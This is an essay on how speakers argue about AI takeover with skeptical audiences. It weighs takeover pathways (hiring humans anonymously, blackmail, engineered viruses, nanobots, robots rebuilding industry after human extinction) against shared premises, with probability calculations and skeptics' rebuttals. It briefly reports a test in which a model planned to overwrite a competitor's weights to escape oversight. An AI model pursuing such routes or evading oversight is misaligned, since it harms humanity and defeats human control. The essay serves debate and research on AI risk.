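# Presenting AI Takeover Scenarios to Skeptical Audiences

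## What a takeover scenario is meant to prove

AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which AI systems suddenly or gradually gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. Geoffrey Hinton, who received the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics, worries that AI could lead to cyberattacks, engineered pandemics, and the loss of control over beings more intelligent than people. Other prominent AI scientists signed a statement on extinction risk in 2023, according to *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

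Anyone who warns that an advanced AI could take control from people will soon be asked how a computer program that has no hands and can be unplugged could do that. Such objections are common enough that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) has separate sections for “AI Is Just Software”, “AI Has No Body” and the complaint that extinction scenarios are science fiction. Some speakers answer with a cyberattack, some with an engineered virus, some with a technology that nobody has built, and some refuse to name a method. The right answer depends on what it has to prove, and speaker and listener often have different ideas about that.

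A takeover scenario describes a course of events that ends in AI takeover. Its pathway is the means by which the takeover succeeds. Many scenarios involve superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Writers on the subject often name molecular nanotechnology as a pathway. The term refers to hypothetical machines that build objects atom by atom, and their feasibility is disputed.

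Existential risk is a wider term than takeover, covering human extinction and any permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as an open takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller AI-induced harms weaken economic and political structures until some trigger causes irreversible collapse. The accumulative kind only partly overlaps with gradual takeover, because society could collapse without any AI in charge. In a gradual takeover, people slowly lose control of politics, the economy and culture to AI systems.

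The skeptics, who doubt that takeover is likely or possible, are a mixed group. Some are members of the public who know the idea from films, some are officials with other priorities, and some are AI researchers who doubt that AI will ever be capable of it. Others object to the topic itself. At a meeting in June 2023, Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic, asked how much serious attention such worries deserve. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites this episode in its review of skeptical arguments from the popular media.

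### Premises and pathways

A necessary premise must be true for the conclusion to hold, so refuting it defeats the argument. Refuting a sufficient pathway, which would bring about takeover by itself, does not refute the others.

Refuting one takeover scenario does not rule out the others, but listeners tend to treat the speaker's example as a necessary premise. They do so naturally, because in most disputes a person who offers a reason and then sees it refuted ought to give some ground. Suppose the speaker has named nanotechnology and the listener, a chemist, shows that the machines could never work. That objection doesn't address the other means a power-seeking AI might use. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, lists many of them. The AI could pay people to work for it, make them promises, persuade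 them, blackmail them, lobby, manipulate political debate, or threaten destruction with biological or nuclear weapons. Carlsmith adds that the main route to power could be largely peaceful, with the AI selling goods and services that people want.

But all of these routes work only if the system is capable enough to carry out the plan, its aims conflict with what people want, and nobody stops it. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* opens with nearly the same argument: people will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, will fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and will make the systems competent enough to gain the power to achieve them. A listener who shows that one of these conditions will not hold has refuted takeover by cyberattack, virus and nanotechnology without discussing any of them.

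Some professional skeptics dispute the argument at this point. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad raises five challenges to the mathematical results that others cite for the claim that artificial agents with widely different goals would all seek power. If his challenges succeed, every pathway loses some of its support. AI systems might still seek power, but the speaker would need another reason to believe that they would.

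A takeover argument strictly needs fewer claims than one might think. It may not need superintelligence, for example, so proving superintelligence impossible might not end the discussion. *AI Survival Stories*, a 2025 philosophy paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes a route without it, in which millions of AI systems of roughly human ability run large parts of the economy and the weapons systems, and compete with people for control. The argument requires enough capability, which might come from great numbers as well as from great intelligence. Before attacking a premise, it therefore helps to ask the speaker whether the conclusion depends on it.

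### How could it, and how would it

Someone who asks "How could an AI take over?" is asking whether a takeover is possible at all. One workable example is enough to answer, because it serves as an existence proof, showing that a takeover can happen but not that it will happen that way. Answering "How would an AI take over?" requires a prediction, with reasons to expect one route over the others. A speaker who predicts a superintelligence's plan also claims to foresee the choices of a mind far better at planning than any human. Some speakers decline to make such a prediction for this reason, usually with an analogy to predicting a stronger chess player's moves.

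“AI has no body” is an objection about what an AI could do. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, replies to it in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argues that an internet connection is enough to obtain money anonymously and to hire people for physical tasks, including synthesizing RNA, without ever meeting them. People already do this. The example answers the objection about the missing body, but it does not establish whether an AI would want to hire anyone or whether a bank would notice.

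In the same exchange, Soares mentions a much stranger pathway, in which nanomachines spread silently until they have entered every human bloodstream and then kill everyone at the same moment. He has an existence proof for part of this too. Ribosomes, the molecular machines that assemble proteins in living cells, already exist, and he thinks they are general enough to open the whole field of nanotechnology to a mind that understands protein folding well enough. But ribosomes show only that construction at the molecular scale is possible. A listener can consistently accept that and reject the claim that an AI could design such deadly machines, get them made and spread them unnoticed.

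The two questions also call for different tests. A scenario in ten exact steps will almost certainly not happen as told, because each added detail can only lower the probability of the whole. (People often judge a more detailed story to be more likely, an error known as the conjunction fallacy.) This low probability is a fatal objection to the scenario as a prediction, but not as an existence proof, which fails only if one of the ten steps could not work. A listener who says "that's absurdly specific" may therefore be right and still have missed the point, particularly if the speaker never said which question the scenario was meant to answer.

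Speakers can offer existence proofs for shared premises as well as for pathways. In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers gave leading AI models an opportunity to escape oversight. One model planned to overwrite a competitor's weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) with its own. So a system whose aims conflict with its operators' can arise, at least in a test designed to find one. Speakers still have to predict how often such systems would arise in ordinary use, and with what result.

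### Five pathways at 5% each

Some arithmetic makes the difference between premises and pathways easier to see. The figures here are invented for illustration and are nobody's estimate. Suppose there are five pathways, each with a 5% chance of succeeding, and suppose they are independent, so that the success or failure of one carries no information about the others. Each fails with probability 0.95. All five fail with probability 0.95⁵, or 0.774, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

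1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%.

If the listener completely refutes one pathway, four remain, and the total probability falls by about four percentage points, to 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%.

Next, suppose that the 5% figures apply only if a shared premise is true, for example that the AI's aims conflict with ours, and that this premise has a probability of 0.3. The total for five pathways is then 0.3 × 22.6% = 6.8%, and for four it is 5.6%. Doubt about the premise lowers the five-pathway total by nearly sixteen points, and fully refuting it would lower the total to zero, however many pathways are listed. On these numbers, a skeptic with limited time should focus on the premise.

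The calculation assumes that the pathways are independent, which favors the speaker. With five pathways at 5% each, the total can be anywhere from 5%, if they all succeed or fail together, to 25%, if no two can succeed together. The independent figure of 22.6% is near the top of that range, and real pathways probably have much in common. Suppose all five depend on one ability, such as building complicated things unnoticed, and the AI has a 10% chance of having it. If it does, each pathway works half the time, independently of the rest; otherwise, none works. Each pathway still has a 5% chance, so a listener who asks about them one by one hears the same numbers as before, but the total is now 0.1 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or 9.7%. Refuting a pathway also counts for far more, because its failure is evidence that the AI lacks the shared ability.

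| Pathways the listener has shown to fail | Chance that another succeeds, if independent | Chance that another succeeds, if all depend on one ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.6% | 9.7% |
| 1 | 18.5% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 14.3% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 9.8% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 0.3% |

After a speaker has lost the arguments over the first four pathways, the fifth still has its full 5% in the middle column. In the right-hand column it has fallen almost to zero, although nobody has argued against it.

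The exchange between Soares and Carlsmith gives some reason to think that the pathways have a common factor. Soares holds that the main bottleneck on a decisive advantage over humanity is good enough thinking, and that thinking alone would probably overcome the difficulty of building nanomachines. Carlsmith replies that nanotechnology and biotechnology seem uniquely frightening to him, and that without them the stories get harder to tell, especially if the AI's ability to hack is limited. He also warns in his report that some kinds of science require laboratories, workers and physical experiments. A listener who rejects nanotechnology for that reason also weakens the case for the novel virus and the exotic new weapon, but not for blackmail or ordinary hacking. The reason for a refutation therefore matters as much as the refutation. Arguing that the chemistry doesn't work removes one pathway,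 while arguing that no mind can skip the experiments comes close to attacking a shared premise.

### A chain of six premises

Carlsmith's report is a well-known attempt to assign probabilities to the shared premises. His argument has six steps and covers the period up to 2070. Each probability after the first is conditional on all the earlier steps having come true.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which confer power (research, strategy, persuasion), that make plans, and that understand what power would gain them: 65%.
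2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use: 40%.
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. This power-seeking grows until it has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity: 40%.
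6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. In a May 2022 note, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but didn't give new figures for the steps.

No step in the list specifies a pathway such as nanotechnology. Nearly everything a takeover scenario describes happens within the fifth step, between the first trillion dollars of damage (about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, by Carlsmith's reckoning) and the loss of human control. Carlsmith is far from sure that the first would lead to the second. He thinks failures of growing severity might lead to recalls, laws and international agreements, and that these could well be enough to prevent it. If a listener's objections to particular pathways lowered the fifth step from 40% to 30%, the product would fall from 5.1% to 3.9%. Lowering the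 third step from 40% to 30% would have the same effect, and the argument over that step is about how hard it is to control a machine's objectives, which involves no story about viruses or robots.

Carlsmith puts little weight on the exact number. Using low and high values for every step gives a range from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varies between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he has been thinking about. He also has two doubts that no single step captures. The whole picture feels to him like one very specific way for things to go, and such pictures usually turn out wrong. Also, most of the people he discusses it with already worry about it.

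### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues ask instead how humanity might survive. They start with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. They then describe four main ways one of these premises could be false, which they call survival stories. In “technical plateau”, scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough. In “cultural plateau”, humanity bans the research. In “alignment”, powerful systems exist but have goals that keep them from destroying us. In “oversight”, people can reliably detect and disable dangerous ones.

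The four stories work like layers of protection, and humanity survives if any one of them holds. The probability of destruction is the probability that the first layer fails, times the probability that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. Someone who gives each story a 50% chance arrives at a 6.25% risk of destruction. The paper's pessimist gives each story 10% and arrives at about 66%. Its strong optimist gives each 90% and arrives at 0.01%, which is 6,561 times lower than the pessimist's figure.

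This approach appeals to a speaker facing the "how" question because it offers no pathway to refute. Cappelen and colleagues say in a footnote that they will not consider whether destruction would come through military weapons, a virus, gradual economic disempowerment or something else. They also say they want the burden of proof to fall on skeptics, who must now explain how humanity survives. Their best argument for this is a calculation showing that a low risk estimate depends on a belief that most people who dismiss the risk have probably never examined. If someone gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of saving us, they must also believe that alignment or oversight would work in at least 75% of the remaining cases to keep the overall risk at 5% or less.

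But the burden of proof shifts only because the method starts from an assumption that skeptics dispute. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, describes the method as assuming that powerful AI systems will destroy humanity and then looking for ways out. Skeptics have no duty to accept that assumption as the default. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, draws the fairer lesson that neither side can treat its own view as true until somebody proves otherwise.

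Dung also points out that any list of survival stories may be incomplete, and each missing story makes the risk look higher than it is. His example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some of them hostile to human goals, in which none can seize control because the others would stop it. A chain of premises leading to catastrophe, like Carlsmith's, makes the risk look lower than it is because it leaves out catastrophes that happen in other ways. So survival stories give an upper bound on the risk, and a chain of premises gives a lower bound. Dung proposes using both and notes that if the lower bound comes out above the upper one, at least one of them must be wrong.

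Cappelen and colleagues accept the point in principle and are happy to add Dung's example as a fifth story, but they doubt that it changes much. They compare themselves to a host who estimates whether a friend will come to a party by listing the likely reasons for staying away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. The list is incomplete, but the estimate is still fairly good. This seems right for parties, because hosts have seen many times why guests stay at home, but nobody has seen a civilisation live through the arrival of superhuman AI.

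The two sets of figures also measure different events, so the similarity between Carlsmith's 5% and the 6.25% above doesn't show that they agree. Carlsmith asks about permanent disempowerment by 2070. Cappelen and colleagues look ahead a few thousand years, include destruction through misuse by terrorists, and exclude cases where AI systems hold political control but allow people much freedom in their private lives. Dung's check would require both sides to settle on one outcome and one date first.

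### Do long chains push the answer down?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, thinks arguments like Carlsmith's commit what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Jeff Kaufman, whom Yudkowsky had accused of committing it, reproduces the charge in full in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). According to Yudkowsky, people make three mistakes. They fail to imagine how much they would have learned if the early stages had come true, so they set the later probabilities too low. They forget that there may be more than one way to reach a stage. They also favor middling probabilities, and multiplying enough of these makes any outcome look improbable. Yudkowsky's main example was the statistician Nate Silver, who had set out six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win.

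Soares suspects that the form of Carlsmith's argument produced his 5% estimate. He argues that a person who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's report contains a six-step version, for which this formula gives about 1.5% (1 in 64), and a three-step version, for which it gives 12.5% (1 in 8). His 5% lies between the two. Soares's own guesses for the three-step version are 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%.

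His deeper complaint is about which side has to carry the chain. Carlsmith's argument requires many things to go wrong together, so survival is what happens if any one of them doesn't. Soares writes the reverse argument. Humanity survives only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, and the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers approach it competently. With moderate-looking values of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. (He offers these as an illustration and doesn't hold them himself.)

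The same complaint applies to *AI Survival Stories*, even though it reverses the burden of proof. Destruction still requires four failures in a row, so middling guesses about each one produce a low estimate of the overall risk. Someone who puts 50% on every failure gets 1 in 2⁴, or 6.25%.

What can one say for the chains? The multiplication itself is beyond reproach. For any three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B),

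and this holds for a hundred events as well. The trouble lies in the numbers that people put in. Kaufman replies that he did use conditional probabilities, and that businesses routinely estimate how many visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates for each step, with far better results than a single guess at the total. He concedes that it is hard to put oneself mentally in a world where the early stages have already happened. His business example is weaker than it looks, because a company can measure each rate and correct it next month, and nobody can do that for the third premise of Carlsmith's argument.

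Carlsmith discusses the danger in the report itself, where he points out that a short argument can hide how many things it requires. In the exchange, he adds that claims differ in how many separate conditions they have. The claim that a shark will eat you while lightning strikes you, shortly after you win the lottery, has several, and dividing it up is the correct way to see how improbable it is. A good formulation has as many steps as the claim has separate conditions. If one hidden factor drives several steps, as the common ability does in the five-pathway example, it should become its own step. In his own case, he thinks "AI arrives", "controlling it is hard" and "we fail" are separate claims, and a person can be unsure about each one separately.

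Carlsmith's three-step and six-step versions both give about 5%, which counts slightly in his favour because the formula predicts a figure several times higher for the shorter one. The evidence is weak, since he wrote the short version after getting used to the long one and was trying to be consistent. Soares made the same comparison on himself and found a modest effect, giving 77% with three steps and about 69% with six. The number of steps therefore explains little of the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77%. They disagree about AI, above all about how hard it will be to build systems that don't seek power, and a better formulation would not resolve most of that disagreement.

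A speaker can inflate the probability of takeover by listing more pathways, just as a skeptic can deflate it by adding more stages. If the speaker isn't comfortable giving any pathway less than a 5% chance, twenty independent pathways imply at least a 64% chance of takeover, and a speaker with some imagination can always think of twenty.

### What an existence proof leaves open

An existence proof shows that takeover is possible. A listener can accept this and reasonably remain unworried, since many possible disasters have a negligible chance of happening. To show that takeover is likely enough to act on, the speaker has to argue for the shared premises, because no number of further examples can show this.

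Often, though, the listener refutes nanotechnology and the speaker moves to a virus. When the listener answers that, the speaker moves to the power grid, and then to something nobody has thought of yet. Each move is legitimate by itself, because each pathway was only an example. But to the listener, this looks like a belief that no evidence could change. If the pathways share a weakness, the listener is right to grow more doubtful with each round, as the right-hand column of the table shows. A speaker who replaces each refuted example with another should therefore tell the listener what would count against the claim.

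A presenter can say briefly what would make them less worried about takeover. Carlsmith writes that he would feel much less worried, at least for the next half-century, if he learned that one or more of his six premises were false. Soares, who is far more pessimistic, says he would give humanity much better odds if AI of general human ability arrived only after 2070. Either statement gives a skeptic something definite to argue about without specifying a pathway to takeover.

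## The skeptics' case against takeover scenarios

Skeptics think well-known takeover scenarios rely on intelligence converting quickly and directly into power, when most of the difficulty lies in that conversion. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, describes a huge population of AI systems based on a modest amount of property, where nobody can shut them down. They make money, recruit human allies and develop weapons until they can overpower civilisation. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who worked with him, describes AI scientists making decades' worth of innovations in months.

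### Why thinking faster might not be enough

If science advanced mainly by adding brainpower, it should have sped up enormously since the 1950s, because the number of researchers, their funding and their output of papers have all grown many times over. Skeptics see no obvious acceleration on that scale. They infer that other factors limit progress in many fields, such as the quality of the available measurements or the need for earlier ideas. Several people often make the same discovery independently at about the same time, which suggests that timing mattered more than individual genius. Experiments also take time, so an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a biologist would still have to wait for cells to grow.

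Believers in fast progress often cite AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. But Go has fixed rules, both players see the whole board, and nobody disputes who won. An AI can't find out whether a drug is toxic by playing against itself. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a better example for the believers because it addressed a real scientific problem, but it learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. An AI may get far more out of good data than people do and still have no quick way to collect new data.

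Building things is slower still. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years from initial design to production at scale, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. Skeptics conclude that even a very intelligent AI would need years to build a new kind of weapon, since the work would require precise machinery, unusual materials, repeated tests and know-how that comes only from practice. But these timelines include the budget disputes and political delays of human organisations, and a job that took fifteen years might be possible in three.

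The AI would also need people to work for it. Napoleon and Genghis Khan won their followers largely through personal presence and a record of success, and it isn't clear how text or video could produce the same loyalty. An AI that relied on a human front man would depend on him, and if it paid its helpers, a government could freeze its accounts. Believers point to Stalin, who became a dictator with only human intelligence. Skeptics reply that he spent years making and breaking alliances, and that he already held a senior post in the party that ran the country. Needing that groundwork would make takeover slower but not much less likely, because a patient AI could also rise within institutions that had come to rely on it. Doubts about an AI's powers of persuasion can also be tested directly. Skeptics were raising these doubts in 2022, when few people had ever talked to a capable chatbot.

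The objection about manufacturing weakens only the scenarios that need a new weapon. The doubt about turning intelligence into power is more serious because it challenges the assumption, shared by all sudden takeover scenarios, that the AI is capable enough to win. It is weakest against gradual takeover, in which people hand over power themselves.

### The nanotechnology dispute

Skeptics' favourite target is a scenario from Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. In it, an AI with internet access emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order. It then bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a crude nanofactory, which builds better machinery, which builds "diamondoid bacteria". These copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, spread around the world on the jet stream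 and then, as in Soares's version, strike from inside human bloodstreams. Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound, meaning a superintelligence could do at least this well and would probably find something better.

In *“Diamondoid bacteria” nanobots*, titotal (2023), a pseudonymous physicist who simulates materials at the nanoscale, investigated how much of this rests on existing science. The phrase “diamondoid bacteria” had no matches on Google Scholar, and it seems to have first appeared online in a tweet from September 2021. The physicist warns that anyone who looks it up and finds nothing will assume that the speaker is making things up. Émile Torres, a prominent critic of the AI risk movement, has already cited the phrase as a reason to dismiss the whole concern.

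The phrase does draw on a real research topic, diamondoid mechanosynthesis, which aims to build diamond-like structures by pressing atoms into place with a mechanical tool. It grew out of Eric Drexler's vision of molecular-scale factories, and in the early 2000s a group around Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle set out to build such a factory. They expected to finish the first three of four stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

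The group never completed the first stage. Its theorists simulated a tool that would carry a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface and leave them there. At that scale, a tool can't simply grip an atom and let go. It has to form a chemical bond with its cargo and then break that bond at the right moment. In the simulations, the tool reached the surface easily, but it usually tore the carbon off again when it pulled away. A tool with germanium at its tip failed four times out of five, and one with silicon failed every time. Neighbouring tools would also have fused together. (A later paper claimed that a better simulation made the germanium tool work every time, which titotal finds odd but doesn't feel qualified to rule out.)

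Only one team tried any of this in a laboratory. Its leader, Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, had publicly criticised the idea before he joined. After ten months of work on diamond, the team had a few blurred images of the surface, and without a sharp image nobody can tell whether an atom has landed in the right place. The researchers then moved to silicon, which is much easier to handle, and had more success, including building a tiny mechanical switch. titotal could find barely any work on the diamond version from after 2013.

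titotal guesses that, at the current pace, the technology is at least sixty years away, if it ever comes. Moriarty, asked about Yudkowsky's scenario, replied that swarms of nanobots “won't be with us anytime soon”. Yudkowsky has been wrong about the timing before, guessing in 1999 that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. Other objections apply to self-copying machines of almost any design. *grey goo is unlikely* points out that large temperature differences can't last at such a small scale, so a nanobot couldn't melt its building material as a 3D printer does. A machine made largely of some rare element would also struggle to find enough of it to reproduce, just as a lack of iron limits the growth of many algae and bacteria.

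The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out in a comment on the post that all of this describes research by humans, and asked whether a million superintelligences could solve the problem in a few years. He put the chance of some very powerful kind of nanofactory at about 50%, but the chance that it would be made of diamondoid at only 5%. He admitted that he had more or less made up the 50% figure, and suspected titotal of doing the same. In contrast, titotal gave at most a 10% chance that a self-copying diamondoid factory is physically possible, and a more than 95% chance that something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria is too.

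Kokotajlo and titotal mostly agree about physics but disagree about what would hold the AI back. Titotal thinks it would be the need for experiments. An AI working in secret could employ people in a laboratory, who work at human speed, or build an automated laboratory, which also takes people and probably several years. Kokotajlo replied that he wasn't assuming secrecy. He was imagining superintelligences with an obedient nation of human helpers, who might build such a laboratory within a year or two. But AI systems that command a nation have already gained enormous power by some other means, so nanotechnology could help them finish a takeover but doesn't explain how it started.

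Kokotajlo also argued that the failure of Yudkowsky's first guess is very little evidence against the technology, since somebody in the nineteenth century could have predicted aircraft without knowing how to build one. That is fair, but the failure is still some evidence, particularly when the speaker chose the example because it seemed the clearest. In November 2023 Yudkowsky wrote that he had mostly switched to saying "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" made people worry that nobody knows how to assemble diamond atom by atom. The new term covers more materials but doesn't address the experiments.

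### What keeps the AI running

Many believers think the argument doesn't need nanobots. Engineered bacteria or viruses could kill people just as well, and an AI that released ten new pandemics a month would need little beyond existing biology. If so, titotal's findings about diamond refute one pathway but leave the danger roughly unchanged.

However, the nanomachines in Yudkowsky's argument both kill everyone and give the AI its own means of production, and a virus can do only the first. An AI that used a virus to kill the people who run the power stations would soon lose its electricity. Believers therefore usually add robots to the scenario, which raises a much broader objection.

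An AI would need chips, electricity and robots, which all come from a human economy. Chips depend on long international supply chains, and power grids need constant attention. Skeptics expect that if the grid's workers disappeared, it would fail within days and the AI's machines would stop within weeks or months. Most who argue this way don't claim that takeover is impossible, only that an AI would first have to automate a large part of the economy, which would take time, and that people could notice and respond.

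The best reply starts from a minimal case in which every human has died and one AI of human ability survives, on a chip with its own solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. Solar panels can last thirty years, chips reportedly last for decades if maintained, and houses and data centres contain many of both. The robots scavenge more panels and chips, repair each other and build more robots, and each new chip runs another copy of the AI. Much later they build a chip factory, which can be far simpler than a modern one because it doesn't have to be cheap or fast. A skeptic can accept that this AI might rebuild an industry, slowly and with difficulty, because nobody would be left to stop it.

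This story assumes that the robots can do varied repair work without human help and that a dangerous AI can run on a few salvaged chips. Skeptics needn't accept either assumption. An AI that needs a large data centre also needs something like a power grid. Both assumptions are about engineering, so this part of the dispute is easier to resolve than most.

An AI's dependence on human industry counts against any scenario in which it kills everyone before it can support itself, whatever weapon it uses. This objection doesn't apply to every takeover scenario, because an AI could keep people alive and working for it, or wait until they had automated the economy for their own reasons.

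### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the picture of AI on which nearly all these scenarios rely, in which AI is treated as a separate species that acts on its own and may become superintelligent. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They describe today's AI as a normal technology, predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, and recommend that people treat it as a tool that they can and should keep under control.

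Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to be slow because a new ability has little effect until people learn new skills and reorganise their work around it. In an O'Reilly article, Narayanan illustrates the delay with figures that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave in 2025. On a given day, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users had been using its reasoning models. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, to be an exception.

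The figures are good evidence about how quickly customers adopt AI, at least as of 2025, but much weaker evidence about takeover, because an AI could break into a bank's systems even if the bank had never adopted it. Slow adoption protects people only if AI gets its power from users who choose to give it, and the two sides disagree about whether that will remain the case.

On policy, *AI as Normal Technology* recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks, which means preparing society to absorb shocks whose form nobody can predict. The essay states a worldview and doesn't try to answer the literature on superintelligence point by point. It challenges the shared premises, above all that AI will become capable and independent enough to take control, but a reader who already accepts those premises will find few direct refutations. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal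 technology*, the two authors acknowledge that each of two contradictory worldviews can seem obviously true to the people who hold it. They were also unimpressed by readers who came round to their view because GPT-5 disappointed them. They suggest that anyone whose expectations for AI change with a single product didn't have much evidence to begin with.

A 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that gradual effects wouldn't show that AI is like earlier technologies, since the effects might be gradual only at first. This seems logically right, because a slow start is compatible with both views. Even if the effects do arrive gradually, that also doesn't rule out a gradual takeover.

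In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at the ICML machine learning conference in Seoul in July, Narayanan (2026) later described the framework as correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity", and explained why recursive self-improvement doesn't greatly worry him. A discontinuity would therefore count against his view, but it is difficult to recognise one early enough to act.

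Slower progress helps only if people use the time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats this as a question common to several pathways and writes it as

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where the first term stands for what AI systems can do at time *t* and the second for the combined ability of developers, governments and technical systems to monitor, constrain and interrupt them. Neither term has an agreed measure, so nobody can calculate the gap, and a growing gap wouldn't by itself prove that control had failed. The formula does make clear why evidence of slow progress in AI can't settle the matter alone. Control might improve more slowly still.

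### Takeover scenarios in policy debate

Some skeptics object to the political effects of these scenarios. In *AI going rogue?*, published in *AI and Ethics*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed the assumptions in academic papers that discuss AI beyond human control. Their search of two large research databases in September 2024 returned 233 results, and 81 peer-reviewed papers remained after they removed duplicates and papers that barely dealt with the subject.

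Almost none of the 81 papers discussed the material, economic or political conditions that AI depends on, such as chips, investment and server farms. Most simply assumed that AI would keep improving. One exception was Thorstad, who argues that hardware progress is slowing, research yields less for the same effort, and any route to better AI will eventually meet physical limits. The reviewers also distrust the many probability estimates in these papers, because they think the numbers seem more precise than they are and give their authors the standing of experts on events whose probability nobody can calculate.

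They advise policymakers to focus less on the worst imaginable outcome and more on how AI is embedded in society now, including who owns it. They call the extinction scenarios "wishful worries", meaning problems that would be nice to have compared with the real ones. They think the scenarios already affect politics. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in a 2023 speech to the European Parliament, and similar fears shaped a California safety bill that the governor rejected. AI companies also benefit, because talk of a machine too powerful to control attracts attention and raises the companies' value.

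The review documents a real gap in the academic literature but doesn't show that the gap invalidates the papers' arguments. A paper that ignores chip supply may still be right about what a capable AI would do. The gap may also be narrower outside journals, where much of this debate takes place and people do argue about solar panels and power grids. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their databases miss part of the field, including critical voices. Their claim that attention to distant risks takes resources from present ones is plausible, but they didn't measure it. Their political history is also strange in places. They credit the investor Marc Andreessen with helping to bring existential risk into US policymaking, although they describe him as an accelerationist, someone who wants AI to develop faster.

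### What doubters in the public said

Doubters among the general public tend to give simpler reasons. In 2023, AI scientists signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That year the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the statement and why. It sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into categories, and one explanation could fall into several.

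| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| AI will stay under our control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical form | 0.6% |

The last row represents two people. The objection that AI has no body, which leads many speakers to look for a dramatic pathway, hardly came up. The most common reason was that other priorities matter more. This isn't about whether takeover is possible, so even a realistic pathway couldn't answer it. It was probably common partly because the statement's wording invited a comparison with nuclear war and pandemics, but many people also brought up climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. Younger respondents were more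 likely than older ones to give this reason (43.3% versus 27.8%).

Those who thought AI would stay under our control were disputing a premise that takeover scenarios share, though often for a poor reason, such as the belief that a program can do only what someone has told it to. The 23.4% who rejected extinction are harder to interpret. Many simply asserted that it wouldn't happen, and some of them might have changed their minds if they had heard a believable account of how it could. Others worried about AI, but not about extinction.

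The respondents came from an online panel, and the researchers didn't weight the results to match the US population. People also don't always know why they believe what they do. Above all, these are early results, and the "not yet" answer has probably aged the most because it depended on what AI could do in 2023.

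## Starting from means that already exist

Some people who worry about AI takeover advise speakers to leave out nanotechnology if they expect an argument about it. When a listener asks how an AI could take over, they suggest that the speaker describe something that people or current AI systems can already do, and bring in stranger possibilities later or not at all.

Suppose somebody asks how an AI without hands could make ice cubes. A speaker can answer that it would order an ice-maker online and pay someone to plug it in. The audience can accept this without believing that the AI is a genius, whereas a speaker who had never heard of freezers would have to argue that a clever enough machine would invent a way of making things cold.

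Chris Anderson, the head of TED, asked Yudkowsky after a talk to sketch one or two ways an AI could break out and start commanding real resources. Yudkowsky began with the usual comparison to chess, and added that people in the eleventh century could build an air conditioner from plans sent back in time and still be surprised by the cold air. Both comparisons explain why nobody can say how an AI would win, but neither gives an example of how it could, which is what Anderson had asked for.

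### What a familiar example gains

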